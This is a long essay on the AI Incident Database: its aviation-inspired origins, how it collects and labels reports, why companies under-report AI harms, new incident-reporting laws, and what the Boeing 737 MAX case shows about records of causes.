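# Aviation's failure records as the model for the AI Incident Database

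## Aviation's failure records and what the AI Incident Database took from them

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free public archive of cases in which self-driving cars, face recognition systems, chatbots and other AI allegedly harmed people or came close to it. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, launched it in November 2020 with backing from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. McGregor took the idea from aviation, which has kept shared records of its crashes and near misses for decades. He argued that AI companies would stop repeating mistakes if they had such a record too.

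### The warning before Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. High crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National Airport, so the crew had diverted to Dulles, where a controller cleared them for the approach while they were still 44 miles out. The captain took "cleared for the approach" to mean that he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, but that minimum applied only closer to the airport. The chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet over the hills further west. The captain discussed this figure with his crew and decided it did not apply to him.

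The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates aviation accidents, discovered that a crew from another airline had also descended to 1,800 feet too soon at the same place about six weeks earlier. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), that crew missed the mountain, landed normally, and realised their mistake only when they reviewed the approach afterwards. They then told their employer, which since January 1974 had let its pilots report safety problems anonymously and promised not to punish anyone for what they reported.

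When the airline looked into it, a representative contacted the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 nautical miles from the airport and watch the flights on radar when they had time. The airline also showed the approach to several of its other pilots, who all read the chart correctly. It decided it didn't need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. It sent its own crews a notice reminding them to check the other minimum altitudes before starting down, but it had no established way of telling TWA's crews.

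The NTSB thought it "most unfortunate" that the October landing had not been reported and investigated more openly, because doing so might have spread the warning. Witnesses told the Board that people did not report unsafe conditions to the FAA and the airlines because they feared punishment. The witnesses wanted a reporting system that gave immunity to anyone who made a report.

TWA itself and the US Air Force had both told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach". The Board listed the FAA's slowness to act on a problem it had known about for several years among the contributing causes. TWA's pilots could have learned of the October warning through a shared archive, but it is less clear how an archive would have helped the FAA, which already knew about the problem.

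### Two kinds of record

The NTSB keeps an archive of investigated cases. Users can filter them by location, weather, severity, aircraft, operator and phase of flight, and can search the full text of the narratives. A single case can take a lot of work to investigate. For Flight 514, the investigators read out the cockpit voice recorder and the flight data recorder, heard public testimony and asked the National Weather Service to calculate how much altimeter error the wind could have caused. The Board adopted a finding of probable cause almost a year after the crash, and sent the FAA 14 recommendations.

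The other record came directly out of the Flight 514 crash. The FAA set up a reporting programme of its own in May 1975, but a regulator that punishes pilots is an awkward place to send a confession. It then turned to NASA, the space agency, which had no part in enforcement or in accident investigation. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives the four principles on which researchers designed it:

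- voluntary: nobody has to file a report;
- confidential: an analyst removes whatever could identify the person reporting;
- non-punitive: reporting does not exist to get people into trouble, and the FAA backs this with a degree of legal protection;
- independent: NASA runs the system, although the FAA pays for it.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent more than 2.3 million first-hand reports to the ASRS. NASA's analysts alert organisations to urgent hazards they can correct, and publish a selection of the reports, without names, in a searchable database.

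The two systems tend to catch different events. McGregor, like people in aviation, distinguishes an accident, which involves substantial damage or loss of life, from an incident, which substantially raises the risk of an accident. In his example, a small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew put it out quickly, but an accident if it burns some of them while they are putting it out. On these definitions Flight 514 was an accident and the October landing was an incident. An accident usually leaves wreckage or injured people, and outsiders hear about it. The October landing left nothing that a passenger or a journalist would have noticed, and the airline learned of it only because the crew reported it.

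### McGregor's argument

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), a short paper from November 2020, makes the case for an AI archive. McGregor observed that even well-meaning developers fail to imagine what can go wrong once people use their systems. Mature industries make up for this by collecting and studying their failures. AI had no such "collective memory", so, he argued, companies kept making the same mistakes in designing and deploying AI.

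Catherine Olsson, a technology researcher, Patrick Hall, who worked in legal practice, and Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management, had each started a list of AI failures. McGregor admired the effort but thought the lists were of little use to someone building a product. A developer who wanted to know about past failures of translation software, for example, had to page through links in a Google document or on the code-sharing site GitHub and hope to find a relevant one. Each list reflected one person's view of what belonged on it, none was comprehensive, and none gave each failure a standard number that others could cite.

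His remedy was a single searchable archive that numbered every failure. Product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers would consult it to avoid repeating those failures. He also expected it to help people win arguments inside companies, because an employee could send a colleague a link to a case. He wrote that once somebody has listed and shared the bad outcomes, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms".

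McGregor's argument is weakest where he claims that companies repeat mistakes because they lack a shared record. He has memorable examples of single failures, such as a social media service that translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", after which police arrested the user. But he gives no example of a company that repeated another company's failure because it hadn't heard about it. Flight 514 is very nearly such an example for aviation, and it would not be surprising if AI had one too, but McGregor simply assumes the claim is true. For the rest of his argument he relies on aviation, crediting the industry's habit of self-examination with part of an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

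### Parts from two models

McGregor took full-text search and filters from the NTSB archive. In the first version of the AIID, a search for "facial recognition" brought up 89 reports. The two archives' filters looked similar but covered different information. The NTSB's fields describe the flight, including the weather and what the aircraft was doing, so a user could find accidents that happened on approach in bad weather. The AIID began with title, source, author, submitter, publication date, incident date and incident number. Nearly all of these describe a document about the failure, so a user in 2020 could find every report from one newspaper but could not filter by the circumstances of the failure in the same way.

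McGregor's reason for this is also his main caveat about the comparison with aviation. Aviation accidents "share a well-defined operational context", whereas people can use AI anywhere. Reports can record the phase of flight and the weather for every airline flight, but it is hard to think of an equivalent list of fields that would suit both a children's video recommender and a self-driving car. He therefore let outside groups add their own taxonomies (sets of labels) as new kinds of failure appeared. This makes cases harder to compare, at least until someone has labelled them.

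The AIID took its numbering from computer security's Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of software security flaws that held 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote. Each flaw gets one permanent number, so a software company, a researcher and a customer can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Other people can also build on the numbers, for instance by scoring how severe each flaw is. McGregor likewise gave every AI incident a number and grouped the reports about it under that number. Each report is one document, most often a news article. Incident 3, for example, began with 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, an airliner whose automated flight control software had come under scrutiny. People disagreed about how much to blame the technology and how much to blame human error, so McGregor wanted readers to have several accounts. The AIID's readers must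 judge the cause for themselves from the press coverage, whereas an NTSB investigation of a crash ends in a finding on the cause.

The ASRS plays no part in this design. The 2020 paper does not mention it, and *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021), the conference version of the same paper, cites it only once, in a list of other industries' databases. McGregor attributes the value of aviation's archive to flight data and the expert investigations that follow an accident. For the AIID, he copied aviation's searchable archive of cases, but not the investigators and protected insider reporting that supply its records. Instead, people could submit links to publicly available documents, and editors would file them.

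This matters most for near misses. The conference version defines an AI incident as any case where AI caused real-world harm or came very close to causing it, so the term covers both what aviation calls accidents and what it calls incidents. By that definition, an AI counterpart of the October landing belongs in the database. But if an engineer notices a dangerous fault, the company fixes it and nobody gets hurt, there is no document to link to unless somebody publishes an account.

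McGregor's position at least partly explains the omission. The FAA could promise pilots leniency because it would otherwise have punished them. McGregor had no penalties to waive and no power to demand a company's records, but a small team could build an archive of published reports in 2020. He has since put much more weight on the part he left out. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) attributes the success of aviation's reporting systems to a culture that treats a first failure as a chance to learn, and he writes that AI does not yet have that culture.

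### A database that passes no judgement

The Partnership on AI also shaped the design. Technology companies fund it, and its board divides seats between companies and civil society organisations, which often want opposite things. McGregor recounts that in 2018 one of the Partnership's working groups briefly considered endorsing a dataset and a competition that Google had announced to reduce bias in computer vision. The group could not endorse them because some members doubted that anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people, so they did not see a less biased system as a clear gain.

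The Partnership had been unable to agree to praise a dataset, so it was unlikely to agree on who was at fault for an AI failure. McGregor therefore kept it out of such judgements. The database would collect differing accounts and avoid any "top-down analysis or narrative", and outside groups would add their own labels and summaries, much as security researchers build on CVE's bare numbers. He even left incidents untitled at first, partly because corporate and non-profit participants would have struggled to agree on titles. The NTSB, by contrast, stated a probable cause in its Flight 514 report and criticised the FAA by name. Neutrality let companies and their critics share one archive, but it also meant that nobody at the AIID was responsible for establishing what went wrong.

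McGregor had begun the work in late 2018. According to Partnership on AI's *Tracking When AI Systems Fail*, the Partnership's own research community saw the need for it after finding no comprehensive overview of AI failures. Olsson, Hall and Pownall contributed their lists to the first collection, as Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* acknowledges. The database opened with more than 1,000 reports.

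The AI Incident Database left the Partnership's care in 2022. On 29 March, the Responsible AI Collaborative (2022) announced that it had been formed out of the database project, had five times the project's earlier funding, and was hiring founding staff. Schwartz (2022), in *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting*, reports that the Collaborative reached full staffing on 12 July. In February 2024 it partnered with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety science organisation UL Research Institutes. According to UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*, the institute took over software development and the Collaborative remained steward of the data.

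Hall, who kept one of the original lists, now sits on the Collaborative's three-member board, and McGregor is its executive director. McGregor is also one of the two incident editors named by the AI Incident Database. By January 2026 the database had passed 5,000 reports and its hosting costs were rising. The FAA pays for the ASRS, while McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, appealed for donations and for sponsorship from AI governance and compliance firms.

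## Who reports failures, and what they risk by reporting

NASA's ASRS reports come from people who were there when something went wrong, many of them describing their own mistakes, while most of the AIID's material comes from people who read about a failure in the news.

### What happens to a pilot's report

If a crew today descended early, as the October 1974 crew did, and landed safely, the captain could report it on NASA's website or on a paper form. Both forms have a strip at the top for the captain's name and contact details.

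NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the report is then handled. Staff stamp it with the date it arrived. Within five working days, two analysts, drawn from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read it and decide how to handle it. If the first officer has also reported the descent, they combine the two reports into one record. If the account is unclear, an analyst can telephone the captain. NASA then returns the strip to the captain as proof of filing, deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original report. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA keeps no copy of the strip and, at that time, had never had a breach of confidentiality.

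The public sees only a minority of these reports. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of them enter the ASRS database.

NASA leaves the reporter's name on reports of crimes and accidents. It sends the crime reports to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and the accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA.

### What the FAA promises in return

The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 91.25* protects people who report failures. It bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, unless the information concerns an accident or a crime.

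This keeps the captain's report out of any case against the captain, but the FAA might hear about the descent from somebody else, such as a controller. Advisory Circular 00-46F, the guidance that the FAA issued in 2021, deals with that possibility. The FAA can still find that the captain broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the captain's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
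- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the captain was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found the captain in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the captain can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she noticed it or should have noticed it.

The returned strip is proof of filing, so a captain who suspects that a controller noticed the descent has a good reason to write to NASA quickly. The FAA says it is lenient because filing a report shows a "constructive attitude" and makes future violations less likely. According to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, the FAA's deputy administrator insisted on strong immunity when the system began, despite a bureaucratic battle.

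The October 1974 crew would probably have qualified for this leniency, but the crew of Flight 514 would not, because their flight ended in an accident. Both protections apply only to enforcement by the FAA, so they do not stop an airline from disciplining a pilot or a passenger from suing. In those cases, reporters are protected mainly because NASA no longer has their names to hand over.

People file many reports under these terms. NASA received about 400 a month in the ASRS's early days and 8,846 in February 2026, and it says the monthly total now generally exceeds 10,000. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the February reports, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, controllers 266, mechanics 260 and dispatchers 233. Military and other reporters sent the remaining 672. The ASRS therefore records much more of what pilots notice than of what mechanics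 notice. Controllers have a separate reporting programme with its own terms, which may partly explain why they sent so few.

### How a news story becomes Incident 1695

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a patient who had agreed to have her first visit to a urologist transcribed by an AI scribe, a program that listens to medical appointments and writes them up. The program falsely wrote in her record that she took psychedelic mushrooms. The AI Incident Database added the article in mid-September as report 7975 and filed it under a new incident, number 1695.

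Each submitted link goes into a queue, where an editor checks whether the event fits the database's definition of an incident and whether the database already includes it. The editors word titles cautiously. In the title for Incident 1695, they wrote that the scribe "reportedly" added the false claim.

People who submit links to the AI Incident Database (AIID) were seldom involved in the incidents themselves. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) counts 5,866 submissions since the database began, fewer than the number of aviation safety reports NASA receives in a typical month. Just 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of them. Most of these contributors told the AIID that they came across an article in their ordinary reading and sent it in, though some set up keyword alerts or used translation tools to search the foreign press.

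An incident database that depends on a small group of readers to find cases can take a long time to record them. In October 2022 a Kansas television station reported that police had arrested a lieutenant for using licence-plate readers to track his estranged wife. The AIID added the case in September 2026.

Still, the database has grown quickly. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in it earlier in 2026. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, counted 1,597 in a copy from 27 July, and by late September the numbering had reached 1697. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the much larger AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which has 9,218 incidents. It gathers news automatically and uses language models to sort it. It groups articles into one incident only if they appear within about four days of each other, so a lawsuit reported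 months after an accident can be listed as a second incident.

### What gets lost on the way

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass before it appears in a public database, and the AI scribe's mistake passed all six. Somebody had to notice the false entry (detection) and realise that the software had made it up (attribution). Evidence of the mistake had to survive (recording) and reach someone willing to make it public (disclosure). A contributor then had to find the article (capture), and the case had to fit the AIID's definition of an incident (scope).

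Because the losses multiply, fewer than 2 in 100 harms would reach the database if each filter let through half of those that reached it. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they certainly differ between kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues expect the database to catch sudden, dramatic failures that obviously involve AI and happen to English speakers with the means to complain. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user is likely to get in, as is a death caused by a self-driving car. Cases of algorithmic bias have a moderate chance, often because somebody takes them to court.

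They give the example of a credit-scoring model that marks people down for living in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. The harm would probably never appear in the database. Each applicant sees only a refusal and cannot afford to investigate, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

A pilot's report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) avoids several of these filters. The pilot was there, usually knows roughly what went wrong, and can send an account directly to the people who run the archive. Some events still go unreported because pilots don't notice them or would rather keep them to themselves. But the ASRS does not depend on press coverage, so it can collect thousands of reports of dull events in which nobody got hurt.

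### What companies tell their investors

The companies that build and deploy AI could fill many of these gaps, since they have the complaints, the logs and the engineers. Two studies from autumn 2026 checked how often they do so in the filings that US-listed companies must make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These filings must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a company can face legal liability for misleading statements in them.

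In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AIID with the OECD monitor and a third public database, AIAAIC, for a total of 9,001 incidents. They used language models to sort the incidents and the companies' filings into 24 types of risk, and checked samples against a human coder. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company did not mention the incident's type of risk in either filing.

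The companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. A company counted as reporting an incident only if one of its SEC filings recognisably referred to the event, to a consequence such as a recall or a lawsuit, or to something the company did in response. Press statements and confidential reports to regulators did not count. In August 2023, for example, Snapchat's chatbot posted an unintelligible image that alarmed some users, and its maker, Snap, confirmed that a software glitch was to blame. In its next quarterly filing, Snap warned investors for the first time that its AI products might "fail to perform as intended", but it did not mention the glitch. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore counted the type of risk as disclosed and the incident as unreported.

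Saying that companies disclosed the risk in the other half of cases is, if anything, too generous. Microsoft's statement to investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing the risk that its Bing chatbot would make things up in long conversations.

Companies' filings covered the type of risk in 67% of cases where a system malfunctioned or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases of damage to society at large, such as disinformation. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned no risk of that kind in its filings before or after. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm mainly when somebody can make them pay for it. That explanation fits the pattern well, although the researchers could not observe what each incident cost.

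Chincholikar and Chawla used the AIID alone and set a stricter test. They matched 307 incidents to 21 listed companies and searched each company's filings from the 12 months after an incident for that incident. They found it in 4 cases. In 3 more, the filings mentioned a legal consequence without properly describing the incident, and in 278 they contained only general language about a similar technology or harm. Most of the incidents that appeared had cost the company money or involved lawyers and regulators. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving car business, Cruise.

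Neither study shows that companies broke the law, because a harm can be serious for the victim but trivial for an investor. The filings also leave out private companies, and OpenAI had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

OpenAI has sometimes published figures voluntarily. In October 2025 it announced that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and it compared how well different models had responded. According to Mengesha and colleagues, OpenAI gave some results only as graphs or relative changes, and provided nothing on its older models. Google had not published a comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026. When a company publishes outside any shared system, it chooses what to count and when to stop counting. The AIID recorded OpenAI's announcement under a single incident number, although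 the problem affects a very large number of people.

### Why companies avoid writing things down

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared pool of incident data. By June 2026 he had concluded that this had not happened as he had hoped, and he blamed liability. To win damages, an injured person has to prove a harm, and an incident report describes one. In a lawsuit, the person's lawyers can demand the company's internal documents, so a frank report could become evidence against the company that wrote it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the result. McGregor thinks many companies instead collect user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

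His explanation is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence that legal advice stops companies from sharing. The two studies of SEC filings are consistent with it, since companies mostly mentioned an incident once the cost or the lawsuit was already public. But they are equally consistent with companies leaving out whatever investors would not care about. Airlines also get sued after crashes, so the threat of lawsuits cannot fully explain the difference between the two industries.

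McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. After the AI scribe's mistake, for instance, the lawyers might require the software to flag any mention of drug use that it cannot match to the recording. Engineers could then fix the problem without circulating an account of what happened to the patient. McGregor admits that such a process could increase the company's liability unless it is carefully designed, and he is working on this with the organisation Arcadia Impact.

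McGregor's proposal for companies might well make one company's product safer, but it doesn't help that company's competitors. In October 1974, an airline similarly sent a notice to its own crews, and the warning never reached TWA. Airlines can now send copies of their internal reports directly to NASA, but McGregor's proposal has no equivalent step.

Copying aviation's approach would be difficult, though. The FAA could waive only its own penalties, not an injured passenger's right to sue, and an AI regulator could not waive an injured user's right to sue. Removing names would also work less well than it does in aviation. Pilots can still learn which airport and which chart caused the confusion from a report that leaves out the pilot's name, but the useful details in a report about a popular chatbot may be enough to identify the company.

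The ASRS also gives no protection after an accident, whereas a large share of the events in the AIID have already hurt somebody. An AI version on the same terms would mainly attract reports of near misses, which are the hardest events for the AIID to collect. Reporting a near miss would carry less legal risk because there is no injury to sue over yet, although a lawyer in a later case could still use the report to show that the company knew about the problem.

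McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, and to label the data clearly as security data. Governments already share information about software flaws through arrangements like CVE, and companies generally accept that this helps everyone. He expects much more resistance to a government database of harms that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. Starting with security is probably politically easier, but it would leave out the AI scribe, the credit-scoring model and most of the other harms discussed here until governments also collected safety incidents.

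### Laws that require reports

Some governments have decided to compel companies to report failures. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires developers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must report to the EU's AI Office instead. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. In October 2026, Chincholikar and Chawla still described their figures as a baseline from before mandatory reporting under the Act.

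California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply only to a handful of companies developing the most advanced models. These companies must report catastrophic harms, security breaches and cases where they lose control of a model, but the public has no right to see the reports. As first enacted, the California and EU laws generally required reports within 15 days, and New York's required them within 72 hours.

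Unlike the ASRS, these laws make reporting compulsory, but only for severe events, and the reports go to officials. A developer in California could comply with SB 53 without any other developer learning from its failure. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required or even encouraged AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026, so Australian law did not require anyone to report the scribe's mistake as an AI incident.

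H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would be a step towards a broader system. According to McGregor, it would define terms such as "hazard", "accident" and "security incident" and create a path to federal incident reporting, beginning with voluntary reports. He welcomed the voluntary start but expected a difficult political fight over the definitions and how serious an event must be to count.

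## What each record says about causes

A report that something went wrong does not usually explain why. When the NTSB finishes investigating a case, it files its report in the archive beside the basic case record. According to McGregor, users then find flight data and an expert examination of the technology and people involved. The AIID's editors do not investigate. They collect articles and add basic facts, such as the date and the companies involved, and sometimes labels. Both kinds of record cover the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which allows a direct comparison.

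### What investigators established about the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, led the investigation and the NTSB took part. The NTSB testified to the Senate Commerce Committee that the evidence its staff had worked with included both flight recorders, a dismantled sensor, simulator sessions, the analysis behind the aircraft's certification, and interviews with airline and maintenance staff.

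The aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. Each side of the aircraft had a sensor for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) reconstructs the flight second by second. The left sensor read about 21° higher than the right one from the take-off run until the recording ended. In just over five minutes MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, and the captain kept trimming it back up. He then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer made mostly shorter corrections, and within a minute the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

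An engineer had fitted the left sensor the day before, and it was misaligned by about 21°. The engineer told investigators that the sensor had passed an installation test. However, the engineer had not recorded the readings, and supplied photographs that turned out to show a different aircraft. The NTSB and Boeing fitted a deliberately misaligned sensor to another aircraft and found that the test should catch an error of this size.

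The crew of the previous flight had experienced the same fault and landed safely. Their captain reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, but left out the stall warning, the difficulty of controlling the aircraft, and the switches the crew had used to cut off the automatic trim. The duty manager at Lion Air thought the problem was a routine defect. As in October 1974, one crew survived a dangerous mistake or fault and the next crew never got the full warning, although this time the captain filed a report.

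KNKT stresses that it does not assign blame or liability. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) explains that KNKT identified nine contributing factors. It counted as a factor anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, including MCAS's dependence on a single sensor.

On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX 8, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed and killed 157 people. Ethiopia's investigators concluded that the most probable cause was MCAS repeatedly forcing the nose down after a false sensor reading. The NTSB publicly disputed parts of their report. It believed a bird had probably knocked the vane off the sensor, and complained that the report left out the NTSB's evidence for this.

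### What an engineer finds in Incident 3

The AI Incident Database's page for *Incident 3* opens with a one-sentence description of the Lion Air crash: faulty sensor data caused an automated system to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Below it, the page listed 18 articles in 2020 and 20 by August 2026. Eighteen of the 20 date from 2018, before KNKT had finished its investigation. The newest is about a jury that awarded $49.5 million to the family of a woman killed in the Ethiopian crash.

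The page wrongly dates the crash to 27 October, though one of its sets of labels gives the correct date, the 29th. Another set, assigned by a machine, attributes the incident to an AI system that lacked "capability or robustness" and caused harm unintentionally after deployment. That description would fit many other incidents equally well.

It is unclear whether the incident belongs in an AI database. According to a note among the labels, nobody could tell whether MCAS used machine learning or just sophisticated rules. The machine-written *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020), from the OECD's monitor, classifies MCAS as AI because it makes automated decisions from sensor data, a standard broad enough that it might also include a thermostat.

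The most useful information about causes is near the bottom of the page, where somebody has added an account of the Ethiopian crash. It quotes the official finding of probable cause, explains that a single false reading could trigger MCAS repeatedly, and links to the Ethiopian report and the NTSB's response. In August 2026 the page still marked the account "unreviewed".

An engineer could therefore learn from Incident 3 that it is dangerous to let one sensor trigger a powerful automatic system. That lesson is important, but the clearest statement of it comes from an official investigation. To learn about the handover between the pilots or the doubtful installation test, the engineer would need KNKT's final report, which the page does not link to.

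Most AI incidents have no official report. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, agree with earlier critics that news coverage generally lacks the technical detail a developer would need to avoid the same mistake. They point to one exception, a 2022 study by Macrae of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 technical, organisational and cultural sources of risk, but could do so only because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings.

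### Labels that compete

Labels could make up for some of this by showing users what the articles have in common. McGregor left the labelling to outside groups, so each group's labels carry its own prefix. In his mock-up, a fairness charity might manage "Fairness:RacialBias" and a consultancy "Industry:Policing", and a user could filter by both. He hoped the different sets of labels would compete for users' attention.

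Two taxonomies became prominent. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed one that classifies harm. Its labellers decide whether the harm was tangible (an observable injury, loss or damage) or intangible (such as a violation of someone's rights). They also separate harm that happened from near misses and from possible future harm. CSET reduced disagreement between its labellers by refining the definitions and examples, but could not eliminate it, partly because people from different backgrounds judge intangible harm differently.

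The other taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), deals with causes. A labeller records what the system was for, how it worked and what technical fault led to the harm. For a face recognition system, the goal would be recognising faces, the method might be a type of neural network, and the fault might be training data that represented some groups of people poorly. The labeller marks each entry as "known" or "potential" and saves the supporting passage from the article with an explanation. Other people can then check the reasoning and change a "potential" cause to "known" if better evidence appears.

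This is a sensible way to handle weak evidence, and it is as close as the AIID comes to a finding on causes. But a "potential" cause is an informed guess about a system the labeller has usually never examined. GMF is also of little use when nothing malfunctioned. For example, a program that makes a convincing fake video of a politician has worked as designed, and the harm comes from the person using it.

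Labelling takes expert time, and each group labelled only a minority of incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. The database has roughly doubled since then. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AIID had added labels from MIT's AI Risk Repository, but that no taxonomy covered the whole database.

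Sidhu and colleagues accept having several taxonomies, since a question about causes and a question about harm need different labels. The patchy coverage is a bigger problem. A search for a particular GMF cause misses every incident that nobody has labelled, so the number of results does not measure how common that cause is. Technical categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a scheme from before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other".

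### Four problems for the editors

An editor has to decide that an event is an incident before anyone can label it. McGregor's original definition required AI to have caused the harm or near harm, but the editors now accept an "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system "is implicated". They can therefore file an incident without establishing that the AI was responsible, which is realistic for people working from news articles.

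Paeth and colleagues, including McGregor and others with long experience running the database, describe four kinds of case that still cause trouble.

Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use. It is just as hard to say when the harm ended, because some families lost their children to foster care. The AIID gives the whole scandal a single incident number, although each family's case could reasonably count as a separate incident.

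A translation program that assumes doctors are men and nurses are women can repeat the mistake for everyone who uses it. If the AI Incident Database gave each mistranslation its own incident number, they would far outnumber all other incidents, but grouping them under one number hides how often the fault occurs.

The AIID includes cases of harm to society, which Paeth and colleagues consider perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. In one case, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud more heavily to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to name anyone a particular recommendation injured, yet the effect on an election could be serious.

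If a company adapts a chatbot for its customers and the chatbot gives one of them dangerous advice, a journalist is unlikely to know how the company set it up or what else the customer typed. Sometimes the developer does not know either, because nobody kept the logs. Even with complete logs, it can be impossible to prove that the customer would have been safe without the chatbot's advice.

The editors have added two categories that help with some of this. One is the "issue", an alleged harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has yet detected, such as a weakness researchers find in a product before it hurts anyone. Issues let the AIID record early warnings without calling them incidents. In 2024 the editors planned to align the category with what the OECD calls a "hazard", a term already common in product safety.

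A "variant" is a repeat of a known incident, with the same system, the same causes and similar harms. The editors list it under the original incident, which is why the Ethiopian crash is on the page for Incident 3. Contributors can submit a variant without a published article, so variants are one of the few ways users can give the AIID a first-hand account.

Variants work well for the mistranslations, because anyone can see that the program has made the same mistake again. They work less well when the cause is hidden. Two self-driving cars of the same model might both brake suddenly on a motorway, one because of a faulty sensor and the other because its software mistook a shadow for an obstacle. An editor with two short news stories could not tell that the faults were different. The Ethiopian crash was an easy case only because official investigators had already compared the two flights.

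### Visible features and hidden causes

In *Why We Need to Know More*, Violet Turri and Rachel Dzombak compared the AIID with two other AI databases and argued more broadly that such labels rely too heavily on what an observer can see. Borrowing terms from biology, they distinguish an incident's "phenotype", its observable features, from its "genotype", the factors underneath. The AIID fields in their comparison included the location, industry, number of deaths and financial cost, none of which would help an engineer find the fault. The fields under the cause of harm would not help either. They covered the type of harm, whether anyone intended it, whether it was a near miss and whether it fell unevenly on different groups.

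They offer NASA's ASRS as a better model. Its categories also describe observable features, but in enough detail that an analyst can work back to underlying factors. For AI, they suggest this might require a system's inputs and outputs, the data used to train and test it, and possibly the model weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Developers would also need to log each change to the data and each retraining, because a system may change between the failure and any attempt to study it.

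Their criticism is largely right, though it applies better to the CSET labels than to GMF, which does try to identify technical causes. GMF's labellers depend on the same news articles as everybody else, so a finer set of categories would not help them much, since they could not fill it in. NASA's analysts can fill in detailed categories because they hear from people who were there. Turri seems to have moved further towards first-hand reporting. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a set of slides for a US government workshop, Turri (2026) proposed a compulsory, federally overseen repository of first-hand reports that officials could investigate, along with an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers.

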